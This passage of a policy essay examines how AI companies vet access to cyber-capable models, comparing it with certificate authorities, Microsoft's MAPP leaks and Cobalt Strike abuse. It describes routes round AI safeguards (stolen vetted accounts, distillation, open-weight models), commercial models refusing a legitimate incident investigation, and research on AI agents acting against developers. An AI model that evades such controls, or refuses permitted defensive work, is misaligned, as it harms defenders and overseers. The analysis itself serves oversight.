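Anthropic named its eleven outside launch partners for Glasswing but described most later members only as a group. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had extended trusted access to "thousands of individuals and organizations". When OpenAI widened Daybreak in August, CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported partnerships with 16 security vendors. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, names several, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco.

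These vendors have good reason to want publicity, because OpenAI lets approved partners build its cyber models into their products and services, and being on the list helps them sell. A firm that uses its grant quietly has no such reason to appear, and a partner that lost its grant could simply disappear from the page.

Neither company appears to publish a full list of grantees or the number of grants it has withdrawn. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic has expelled no firms or fifty. Zero expulsions could mean that the vetting is excellent or that the monitoring fails to detect misuse.

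TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI's list of controls on access: identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations. All of these are between OpenAI and the user, and none gives a third party anything to check.

### What the companies could log in public

A public log could cover the grants themselves, what people do with them, or the findings that result. The costs differ a great deal.

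| Log | Example of an entry | Cost to clients | Danger to unpatched software | Who might spot a bad entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | A testing firm has had Red Team Access since 3 March | Low | None directly | A company whose identity somebody has stolen |
| Use | The firm attacked a retailer's login page on 9 April | High | High | The target, if the entry names it |
| Findings | A named library lets an attacker run code remotely | Varies | Very high until users install a fix | The library's maintainers |

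The log of grants is the most promising. Fox Tempest very likely used stolen identities to get signing certificates. If somebody applied to Anthropic the same way, the real company could find a grant in its name that it had never applied for. A retailer about to hire a tester could also check that her firm had the access it claimed.

Thieves could use the log to choose which accounts to steal, and an independent researcher who studies a government's spyware might have good reasons not to appear in it. An AI company could list organisations by name and publish only a count of individuals. It could then protect individuals from impersonation by confirming each new grant of access through contact details it had found independently.

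The log of grants would not have revealed that the tester went beyond her contract, because her firm's entry would have been correct in every detail.

A log of use might have caught her, but a public one would reveal who had hired whom and which systems they were worried about. Hashing the targets' names wouldn't hide them, because an ordinary computer could hash all of the few hundred million registered domain names in minutes and look for matches.

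A private query service would be safer. The haulage company could prove it controls its domain by posting a token, as it would for a certificate, and then ask Anthropic whether any stored session names that domain as a target. The query would have found the tester's session if she named the domain when she told the model the company was a client. It would have failed if she had worked on a copy of the software without naming a target, or if Anthropic had already deleted the session. The service would also cause trouble for legitimate tests. Companies often hire people to attack them without telling their own IT staff, who usually control the domain and could use the query to find out.

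A log of findings would give attackers instructions if it were published before the flaws were patched. Waiting for patches would leave the log mostly empty, since most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no known fix. Publishing a hash of each finding could avoid both problems.

### What a published hash can prove

Suppose a defender discovers a flaw on 2 March. She wants to be able to prove later that she knew about it then, without revealing it now. She can do the following:

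1. She writes a report of the flaw and adds a long random string to the end.
2. She hashes the whole file and publishes only the hash.
3. After users have had time to install a patch, she publishes the file itself.
4. Anyone can hash the file and check that the result matches what she published in March.

The random string stops an attacker from guessing the report and checking the guess against the hash. Suppose her report is a standard sentence that names one of 50,000 functions in a program and one of 20 types of flaw. Only a million such sentences are possible, and without the random string an attacker's laptop could hash them all in about a second. A random string of 128 bits multiplies the possibilities by 2¹²⁸, which makes the search infeasible.

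She also has to publish the hash somewhere she can't change it later. A Merkle tree like Certificate Transparency's would work, as long as outsiders save copies of the signed roots. The mathematics of certificate logs therefore works for findings too, although no browser enforces it.

When she opens the file, she proves that somebody had that exact text by 2 March. If the maintainers received her report only on 10 September, they would know that she or her employer had known about the flaw for 192 days. This would help check whether an AI company or a large grantee is keeping its promise of prompt disclosure.

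But the hash can't prove that she was the first to find the flaw, since someone else may have found it in January and published nothing. It also can't prove that she kept the flaw secret or never used it. If she never reveals the file, nobody learns anything from the hash. She can also leave out the findings she plans to misuse.

An AI company could at least partly prevent that last problem by hashing every exploit as its model produced it. Police who later found an exploit on the tester's laptop could compute its hash and look for a match, but they wouldn't find one if even a single character of the code had changed. The original session would be more useful, because police could read it and compare it with the altered exploit. They couldn't do this if the AI company had deleted the session after 30 days.

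### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider working inside an AI company could read records that nobody can publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

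It is unclear whether any of them may examine access grants. METR's published work inside the companies has had a different subject. In the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR was assessing the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. Someone who is good at assessing that risk may have no experience of checking whether a penetration tester lied about her client.

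If the companies did extend the evaluators' remit, sampling would be a fairly good way to detect careless vetting. Suppose an AI company has made 400 grants and handled eight of them badly. An evaluator who checks 60 at random has about a 73% chance of finding at least one of the eight. But she has only a 15% chance of checking any particular firm, so she would probably miss the one firm that employed a rogue tester. Unlike the auditors whom Hurst criticises, she might be able to choose the sample herself, but she would still check only some of the grants, whereas any site owner can search the public certificate logs for her own domain name.

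An evaluator could also publish how many applicants the company refused, how many grants it withdrew and how long it took to notice misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish most of these numbers themselves now, since a count of withdrawn grants doesn't identify a client or reveal an unpatched flaw.

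## How many gatekeepers must agree, and what they gain

If Anthropic finds out that the penetration tester attacked the haulage company and expels her firm, the firm can apply to OpenAI the next morning. Anthropic's guide for applicants doesn't mention exchanging information with other AI companies, so OpenAI may never hear about the expulsion.

A certificate authority (CA) expelled by Chrome can't stay in business by relying on other browsers. Its customers are website owners, and a bank won't buy a certificate that gives Chrome users a full-page warning, even if every other browser accepts it. After Google decided that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, Mozilla and Apple followed, and by the end of January 2025 Entrust had sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo. The precedent's fourth premise is that refusals by AI companies have the same combined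 effect.

### One refusal or one approval

Suppose there are four gatekeepers, each wrongly accepts 5% of bad applicants, and their mistakes are independent. A bad applicant who needs all four to accept him succeeds with probability 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If he needs only one, he fails only when all four refuse him, so he succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. That is about 30,000 times more likely, even though the gatekeepers are equally careful in both cases.

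| Gatekeepers | Bad applicant needs all of them | Bad applicant needs any one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 4 | 0.000625% | 18.5% |

The row for two gatekeepers is closest to the present situation, where the gatekeepers are Anthropic and OpenAI. If another company opened a program just as careful as theirs, a bad applicant's chances of getting into at least one would go up.

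Honest defenders also benefit when one approval is enough. If each of four gatekeepers independently refuses 5% of them by mistake, requiring all four to agree would shut out 18.5% of honest applicants, while requiring only one approval would shut out 0.000625%. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says OpenAI's system kept rejecting him although he already belonged to Anthropic's program. He could still work with Claude, as could an attacker whom OpenAI rejected and Anthropic approved.

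### When gatekeepers make the same mistakes

Real gatekeepers' mistakes are correlated because they rely on similar evidence. Browser makers read the same audit reports about a CA. Anthropic and OpenAI both check identity documents and business details, so a stolen identity that fooled one would probably fool the other.

Suppose 2.5% of bad applicants have stolen identities good enough to fool every gatekeeper. Each gatekeeper also makes enough separate mistakes with the other bad applicants that it still accepts 5% of all bad applicants.

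| How the four gatekeepers' mistakes are related | Accepted by all four | Accepted by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.000625% | 18.5% |
| Half of them shared | 2.5% | 12.1% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% |

If four gatekeepers share half their mistakes, a bad applicant is 4,000 times more likely to get past all of them than if their mistakes were independent. If they all make the same mistakes, four gatekeepers are no better or worse than one. The researcher's experience suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI don't always agree, but one case isn't enough to tell how often they disagree.

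The figure for all four root programs also makes the certificate system look safer than it is, because a CA accepted by only one program can still endanger that program's users, as Fina did on Windows with its certificates for 1.1.1.1. Someone who runs a CA to spy on people, rather than to sell certificates, may need acceptance only from the browser his victims use. His chance of being accepted by at least one program is 18.5%, the same as the attacker's chance of being accepted by at least one AI company.

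Browser makers still have two advantages over AI companies. They can put a CA that needs customers out of business, and a mistake by one root program mostly hurts users of that company's software, whereas a mistake by an AI company can hurt people who have never used its products.

### How long a refusal matters

An attacker may not need any company's approval. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Once one of these models is good enough for what an attacker wants to do, he can use it even if every company has refused him access to its own models.

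Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, say past trends suggest that open-weight models lag the best models by about eight months. Their figure is for AI models in general, and the gap in hacking skill could be wider or narrower. If it were also eight months, open-weight models would match April's Claude Mythos Preview in early December and GPT-6 Cyber around July 2027.

How much time defenders gain from a refusal also depends on the target. A well-defended bank may be safe from everything but the newest models. A hospital server that nobody has updated for three years may be vulnerable to a model that has been free to download since last year, in which case refusing the attacker gains no time.

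The July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face gives some idea of what open-weight models can do. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, recounts that Hugging Face's security team first tried to investigate with commercial AI models. The team had to show them the intruder's commands and exploit code, and the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. With AI, it reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, work that usually takes days.

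Reconstructing an attack is probably easier than inventing one, so this is weak evidence that open-weight models can match Mythos at finding new flaws. It is better evidence that a competent team can continue when every commercial model refuses to help. At first, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether its attacker had used a commercial model or an open-weight one.

Attackers can also steal a vetted user's account to reach a restricted model, or train their own model on its answers, which Ee and Kraprayoon consider very hard to prevent. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, US officials were reportedly concerned in June that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

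Refusal therefore delays attackers, and some researchers call this delay an adaptation buffer. Its value depends on what defenders do in that time. Nearly seven months after the launch of Mythos Preview, maintainers had released fixes for only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If the eight-month estimate is right for hacking too, many of those flaws will still be unfixed when attackers can find them without anyone's permission.

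### What a gatekeeper earns by saying yes

Browser makers generally earn nothing from admitting a CA, but Google, Microsoft and Apple have a conflict of interest because they run CAs of their own. When Chrome dropped Entrust, Google was punishing a company in a market where Google also operates, giving certificates away. Google had published its reasons, though, and anyone could compare them with the public record of Entrust's failures.

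An AI company sells the access it grants, so each approval can bring in a paying customer. Axios noted in June that Anthropic and OpenAI were considering a stock market listing, which gives them another reason to increase sales.

Both companies also sell security products. Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, can run on Mythos 5, and OpenAI calls Daybreak its "cybersecurity product suite". The two companies may therefore compete with the security firms they vet.

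If one of those firms wants to sell its own scanner built on Mythos, it needs a separate approval for each product under Anthropic's current guide. The firm must tell Anthropic what the product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it.

These are sensible safety questions, but the answers also give Anthropic a description of a competitor's product, and Anthropic has the power to keep that product off the market. I know of no public sign that Anthropic has refused a rival for commercial reasons, but a refused rival would have trouble telling whether the reasons were commercial.

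The companies have an incentive to admit too many applicants to earn revenue, but also to refuse competitors to protect their own products. Neither incentive has anything to do with whether an applicant is trustworthy.

Other incentives are healthier. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security work, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidies to critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Credits cost a company less than their face value and may win it future customers, but they reach people who couldn't pay. An AI company could also lose far more than a vetted user's fees if investigators traced a major attack to that user.

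Some of that cost falls on the customer. OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Cyber, written before the program was renamed Daybreak, require a business customer to cover OpenAI's liabilities if misuse of the customer's account harms a third party, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. This gives an honest testing firm a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it would not deter a shell company with no assets. The clause also protects only OpenAI, so the haulage company would still have to find out whom to sue.

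### Sole discretion

The rules a CA must follow are public, but browser makers still make the final decision. Mozilla's policy lets Mozilla remove a CA's root at any time and for any reason. On paper, that is as much discretion as any AI company has.

Mozilla questioned TrustCor on a public forum, where outsiders could judge both the company's answers and whether Mozilla was being fair.

Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, according to its guide. OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access went further, letting the company take any action it thought necessary to protect its services "or its business", including ending a customer's access without a refund. A firm that had broken no rule could lose access under that wording. Software contracts often contain such clauses, but losing access to most software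 doesn't cut a firm off from the only lawful way to get an ability that other defenders have.

The admission criteria also leave room for judgement. Anthropic lists the documents it wants, but warns that having them doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI said it weighed factors such as identity, risk and intended use.

Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days and keep any lower tier they have been given. The guide describes no appeal against a refusal or a withdrawal. On OpenAI's forum, a support employee told the rejected researcher that verification allowed neither retries nor appeals, and that support could not override or explain the result. The researcher pointed out that the error page had told him to try again, and said a colleague on the same team had passed verification after a few attempts on different devices.

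Another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), describes a worse case. A user wrote that he lost Daybreak Blue access after more than a month because of a technical fault, which OpenAI confirmed. OpenAI asked him to verify again, and the new check found him ineligible. Support said it could not restore the old result. A second user reported the same problem in August.

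People whose applications go smoothly rarely write to a support forum, so these threads don't show how common such errors are. They do suggest that the staff who handled complaints had no power to correct a mistake, even one the company had admitted.

AI companies have a good reason not to explain refusals. A fraudster who learns that his business registration gave him away can forge a better one. AI companies also have far more applicants than root programs do. But a second reviewer could re-examine a disputed case without telling the applicant anything, and would probably have spotted a technical fault.

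### The government as a second gatekeeper

Applicants for Anthropic's top tier, Specialized Access, face a second gatekeeper because the US government joins in the review. If each gatekeeper wrongly accepted 5% of bad applicants, judged independently and could refuse anyone, 0.25% of bad applicants would get through.

In practice the second check is weaker than that. The two reviewers work together, so they probably share many mistakes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, also reports that existing Glasswing members enter the top tier without a new approval for models they already use. In June, Fortune (2026) put the number of members at about 200 firms. A joint review of access to Claude also doesn't stop an applicant from using another company's model.

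The Commerce Department has been more directly involved in choosing recipients. When the department began to lift its June export order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that there were now enough safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to GovCon Wire. Anthropic described these partners to Fortune as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. So for a few days, a defender needed approval from both Anthropic and the department to use that model. Some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview, Techzine reported, citing Bloomberg.

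Officials have also fought over which part of the government should have this role, a dispute that one person described to the Washington Post as a "knife fight". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* collects the reporting from the spring. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large centre under the Director of National Intelligence to evaluate new AI models. Commerce officials objected because their department already had a centre that tested models under voluntary agreements and had completed more than 40 evaluations.

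The outcome matters for defenders because intelligence agencies break into foreign computers as part of their work. An agency that wants to use a flaw has a reason to keep it unpatched, and so may have a reason to keep a strong model away from people who would find and report the flaw. This conflict of interest is at least as serious as the one an AI company has when it vets its competitors.

### CISA's nine-week wait

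The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services from attack, and would be near the top of most lists of defenders who should get a new tool early. But two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA didn't have it, although some other agencies did. One was the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

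In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders in federal agencies had no clear direction on how to get or use the model. A day later, Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that officials were considering having CISA scan other agencies' networks with it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that by 17 June CISA had had full access for about a week. That was roughly nine weeks after the launch, and the White House had still given CISA no clear guidance.

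It is unclear whether Anthropic, the White House or CISA itself caused the delay, but the government's involvement didn't put CISA, the main civilian defender, first in the queue.

CISA's position was still uncertain in November, when Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the task force did not include the agency. Experts told him that without CISA, the group could have trouble working with the companies that run critical infrastructure. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) that vetted government security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through a version of Amazon's cloud built for US government work.

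### Who should decide

Some people would leave the choice to the companies. Mowshowitz quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, as accusing security officials of using the Mythos scare to build permanent new institutions in Washington. According to Mowshowitz, Sacks thought OpenAI and Anthropic had acted responsibly, so there was little to fix. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, particularly opposed giving the job to the security agencies. He recalled that they had fought strong encryption and pressed for back doors.

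The history of certificates supports Chilson's worry. Mueller notes that early laws on government-run CAs gained momentum partly because they suited "key escrow" proposals, which would have given the authorities access to users' private keys. Government officials who decided who could search for software flaws might be tempted to use their position for spying too. A company can also set limits for the state, at least on paper, as OpenAI does by forbidding offensive operations in its terms for government users.

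Mowshowitz replies that nobody can count on private labs to always act responsibly. The objection is stronger because an attacker needs only one careless company. Sacks was judging two companies over a few months, and the next company to build such a model may be less cautious than either.

Others want public rules. In a paper for Aspen Digital, four authors from the cable company Comcast argue that individual organisations should not decide who gets early access, however well they mean. No AI company knows all the technology used in power grids, phone networks and banks, so a private list will leave gaps. Firms left out can only guess whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships, while their competitors on the list gain an advantage with customers.

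The authors want a public framework to settle who is eligible, what recipients must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and who sets the rules and penalties. They don't want a licensing regime. Comcast runs communications networks and would probably be eligible itself. Noopur Davis, one of the authors, also sits on Entrust's board.

Public rules of this kind could make access fairer, and the proposal would give a refused applicant much more basis for contesting the decision than she has now. But without licences, a company could ignore the framework and admit whomever it liked, including applicants other companies had refused.

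A third group thinks the debate focuses too much on keeping people out. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restricting access gains time, but they say it also delays useful products, makes AI companies' claims about their models harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They worry most about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often lack the staff to use a model even if they get access to one. They propose a government-backed effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The effort would pick the defenders who most need help, turn models into tools that suit them, and pay for engineers to install the tools. They point to a federal health research program that is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

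Ondrejka also argues for wider access, but for verified defenders. He is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes military planning software, and he discloses that the company has a commercial interest in the rules. He concedes that verification doesn't remove the danger, because intruders can steal a verified user's credentials.

The Hugging Face case is a good argument for approving defenders before they need help. A team with an intruder in its network can't wait two days for a decision. Even approval may not be enough, depending on the tier. Pogorelec describes Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges that require a multistage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. Without a grant, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Anthropic mostly intended this, since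 the tier isn't meant for attacks. But a defender who has to rerun an intruder's attack to see how it worked could be blocked again.

If open-weight models do catch up within about eight months, the case for wider access is strongest for hospitals and utilities, because excluding them wouldn't protect anyone for long and they need more time than most to prepare. The case is weaker for a small, unknown testing firm that wants the strongest attack tools. It would lose some business by waiting, but wrongly approving it could do much greater harm to other people.

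## What happened when flaw details and hacking tools went to vetted recipients

Other suppliers gave dangerous security material to vetted recipients before AI companies did. Since 2008 Microsoft has told selected security vendors about flaws in its products before it tells the public. Makers of attack-simulation software screen their customers, and governments have tried to control who can buy such software from abroad. In each case, the recipient's intentions matter, the supplier can't recall what it has handed over, and there is no public log of what recipients do with it. If these features cause as much trouble as the comparison with certificates suggests, we would expect that some vetted recipients leaked or misused the material, that they were expelled too late to undo the damage, and that outsiders found out mostly by luck.

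### A head start for security vendors

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers then study the fixes to find the flaws, and security vendors once had to do the same before they could protect their customers. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives vendors details of the flaws before the fixes are released.

Suppose a vendor sells a network filter that hospitals put in front of their servers. Before its monthly release of fixes, Microsoft sends the vendor a technical description of each flaw, and occasionally proof-of-concept code, a short program that triggers the flaw to show that it is real. The vendor's engineers write a signature, a pattern the filter uses to recognise traffic trying to exploit the flaw. On release day the filter can start blocking attacks, even if the hospital takes a month to install Microsoft's fix.

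Microsoft now gives partners information six hours, 24 hours or five days before the release, depending on their tier. A few invited partners also help test the guidance. To join, a vendor must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, show that it can keep the data safe, and disclose any duty to report flaws to anyone else. It may not make or sell attack tools, which Microsoft says include penetration-testing tools.

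Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* calls the requirements "objective, measurable, and tailored", which is mostly fair. The ban on attack tools is particularly useful because it means Microsoft doesn't have to distinguish hired attackers from criminals. Anthropic and OpenAI can't use this ban for their upper tiers, which exist for people who attack systems with permission.

Within 30 days of each release, partners must also tell Microsoft which flaws they wrote protections for and supply data on how those protections performed. A good report is evidence that a partner used the information for defence, but it doesn't rule out that someone at the company also passed it on. Microsoft can suspend or expel partners. It also lists members on its website, so outsiders know more about who belongs to MAPP than about who holds an AI access grant.

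### The flaw's discoverer recognised his own code

On 13 March 2012 Microsoft fixed a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature that lets people control one computer from another. Code that triggered the flaw was soon circulating on the internet. Microsoft's *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) said that the code could crash an unpatched machine, but that the company knew of no public code that could take one over. It also acknowledged that the details of the code appeared to match what Microsoft had shared with MAPP partners.

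SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* explains how people traced the code. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own work in it. He had given that work to the Zero Day Initiative, which rewards researchers for flaws and passes them to the software's makers. The initiative denied leaking it. The file also contained markers that Microsoft's security response team used, so it had evidently passed through Microsoft. In May Microsoft removed Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese network security firm, from MAPP. In *MAPP Update*, Wee (2012) announced that DPTech had breached its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had strengthened its controls. DPTech's reasons for the breach never became public.

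The case fits the predictions closely. DPTech was a real security vendor, so a check of its business would have found nothing wrong. Expelling it protected flaws that Microsoft had not yet shared, but the leaked code was already public and still worked against anyone who hadn't installed the fix. Auriemma also discovered the leak only because the leaker was careless. If the leaker had rewritten the code, or kept it private and used it on a few targets, Auriemma would have had nothing to recognise.

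In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign. That case produced no comparable public evidence.

### What anyone can prove about SharePoint

The 2025 attacks on self-hosted servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, were much more serious. Their timing looks suspicious, but their origin is even harder to establish.

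| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher from the Vietnamese firm Viettel demonstrates a SharePoint attack at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, and wins $100,000 |
| 24 June and 3 July | Microsoft notifies MAPP partners of the flaws |
| 7 July | Microsoft notifies partners again, and attackers start trying to exploit the flaws |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases fixes, which turn out to be incomplete |
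| 18 July | One group begins using the flaws to install ransomware |
| 19 July | Microsoft publicly warns customers about the attacks |

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) lists among the attackers two Chinese state groups and a third group that Microsoft thinks is probably based in China. Attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency responsible for designing and maintaining the country's nuclear weapons.

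Dustin Childs, head of threat awareness at the Zero Day Initiative, supplied the dates of the partner notices. Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025) quotes him as saying the most likely explanation was that "someone in the MAPP program used that information to create the exploits", though he did not know which vendor was responsible. His best argument was that the attackers' method also bypassed the fix, which Microsoft had not yet released when the attacks began. Microsoft then gave partners no guidance on two related flaws. Childs wondered whether it had stopped trusting the program, but said its staff might also have been too busy.

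There are other explanations. Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* quotes Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable, who noted that another researcher had reproduced the attack with help from Google's Gemini. The attackers might have done something similar. Reproducing a known attack is easier than finding a new one, but the contest had shown in May that an attack on SharePoint was possible. Childs isn't a neutral witness, because his organisation ran the contest and the details could have escaped from there instead.

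Attackers had a working exploit before customers had a fix, and MAPP partners had received details by then, but these dates don't show that the exploit came from a partner. Microsoft investigated, and in August its spokesman would say only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Microsoft knew what it had sent, to whom and when, and it still couldn't publicly name a source. An AI company could have the same trouble identifying the source if an exploit made by one of its users turned up in the wild, unless it still had a record of the session.

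### Microsoft changed what it sends

In July 2025, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to partners in countries where companies must report flaws to the government, without waiting for proof. Those partners now get a general written description instead. The spokesman said it would arrive at the same time as the fix, whereas Microsoft's current rules allow six hours' notice.

The change mainly affects China, where a 2021 law gives anyone who identifies a flaw 48 hours to report it to a ministry. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to MAPP. If one of them received the notice of 24 June, and if the law covers flaws that a company learns about from Microsoft, it had to tell the ministry by 26 June, 12 days before customers had a fix. With six hours' notice, the legal deadline falls 42 hours after the fix comes out, though a partner could still report sooner.

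Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, called the change "fantastic" because Chinese members have to respond to incentives from their government. That reason applies even if all of them are honest. Microsoft also doesn't have to guess at a partner's loyalty, because it can look up whether a country has such a law. The drawback is that honest Chinese vendors and their customers now get protection later.

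Withholding the code helps only while turning a description into an exploit takes real work, and models such as GPT-6 Cyber are making that work much quicker. Sharing only a written description probably gave defenders more time in 2025 than it does now.

### How Cobalt Strike reached criminals

MAPP excludes the makers of attack tools. Fortra, a security company, sells one of the best-known attack tools, Cobalt Strike, to penetration testers. After getting into a client's network, a tester uses it to install a small program called a beacon, which connects to a server the tester controls and receives commands from it. The tester can then explore the network as a real intruder would, to show the client whether its staff notice.

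Fortra vets its customers and restricts what they may do with the software. According to Krebs on Security (2022), the ransomware gang Conti got around the vetting by paying a legitimate company about $30,000 to secretly buy a licence on its behalf, on top of about $30,000 for the licence itself. The company would have passed even a perfect identity check, because it was real.

Many other criminals used cracked copies, which are stolen older versions altered to run without a licence. SiliconANGLE (2022) also reported an alleged leak of the source code in 2020. Greg Sinclair, a Google security engineer whom Bitdefender quotes, said the unauthorised versions were just as powerful as the paid ones but couldn't easily be upgraded. Fortra could therefore withhold new versions from criminals, but the copies they already had kept working.

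Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware that criminals spread with cracked copies of security tools to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The attacks forced hospitals to cancel procedures and delay chemotherapy. Microsoft also saw attackers working for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies.

Fortra could not see what a cracked copy was doing. Victims and the security companies that protected them noticed the misuse, as did researchers who scanned the internet for the servers that beacons connect to. Google tried to make Cobalt Strike easier to spot by publishing 165 detection rules. Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers* noted that some attackers had already switched to similar products such as Brute Ratel.

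### Taking away the servers

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share information about threats, to disrupt the infrastructure behind the cracked copies. The order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, who could take the criminals' servers offline. A beacon in a hospital's network could then no longer receive commands from those servers. The order couldn't delete the copies on criminals' computers, so they could set up new servers and try again, as Microsoft expected when it said the action was "not one and done".

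Police joined in on a larger scale in June 2024. Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024) describes a week in which police flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, providers had taken down 593 (86%). Preparation took almost three years and involved police from seven countries, more than 40 coordination meetings and almost 1.2 million technical clues from the private sector.

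In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* adds that Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains. Once somebody had detected a malicious server, taking it down now took under a week on average in the United States and under two weeks across the world.

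This is the best evidence against the prediction that a supplier can do almost nothing once copies have leaked. It comes from Fortra, which has a commercial interest in cleaning up its product's reputation, but police and internet providers did much of the work and their own figures support Fortra's. A more serious problem is that the 80% counts copies of only one product, so an attacker who switched to Brute Ratel would improve Fortra's figure while doing just as much harm. The takedown times also start when somebody detects the server, which a criminal may already have been using for weeks.

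The takedowns worked because Cobalt Strike has to communicate over the internet, where investigators can scan for it. An exploit saved on a penetration tester's laptop doesn't connect to anything until she uses it, so a scan can't find it. After breaking in, she would usually need a way to control the victim's machine, and the people who hunt for Cobalt Strike servers might find hers. They might then be able to stop the attack, but only after the victim had lost control of a computer.

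### Export controls caught the defenders first

Fortra's customers must also comply with export controls. Internationally, these go back to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and then control exports under their own laws. In December 2013 the group added products connected with "intrusion software" to its lists. European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents, and the new entry was meant to stop these sales.

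Under the entry, intrusion software must avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It must also extract or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. The countries controlled the products that generate, deliver or direct intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

That description covers a spyware company's control panel, but also a good deal of ordinary security work. To convince a foreign company that its product has a flaw, a researcher often has to explain how to make the program run instructions from outside, and that explanation looks very much like controlled knowledge.

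In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. US law can treat a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office as an export, and Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The same year Hewlett-Packard, which then owned the Zero Day Initiative, pulled out of a Pwn2Own contest in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty about export controls. The department received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and never put the rule into force.

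Researchers objected mainly that the entry described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. Governments eventually accepted much of this objection. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. The United States introduced its controls in March 2022, with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports.

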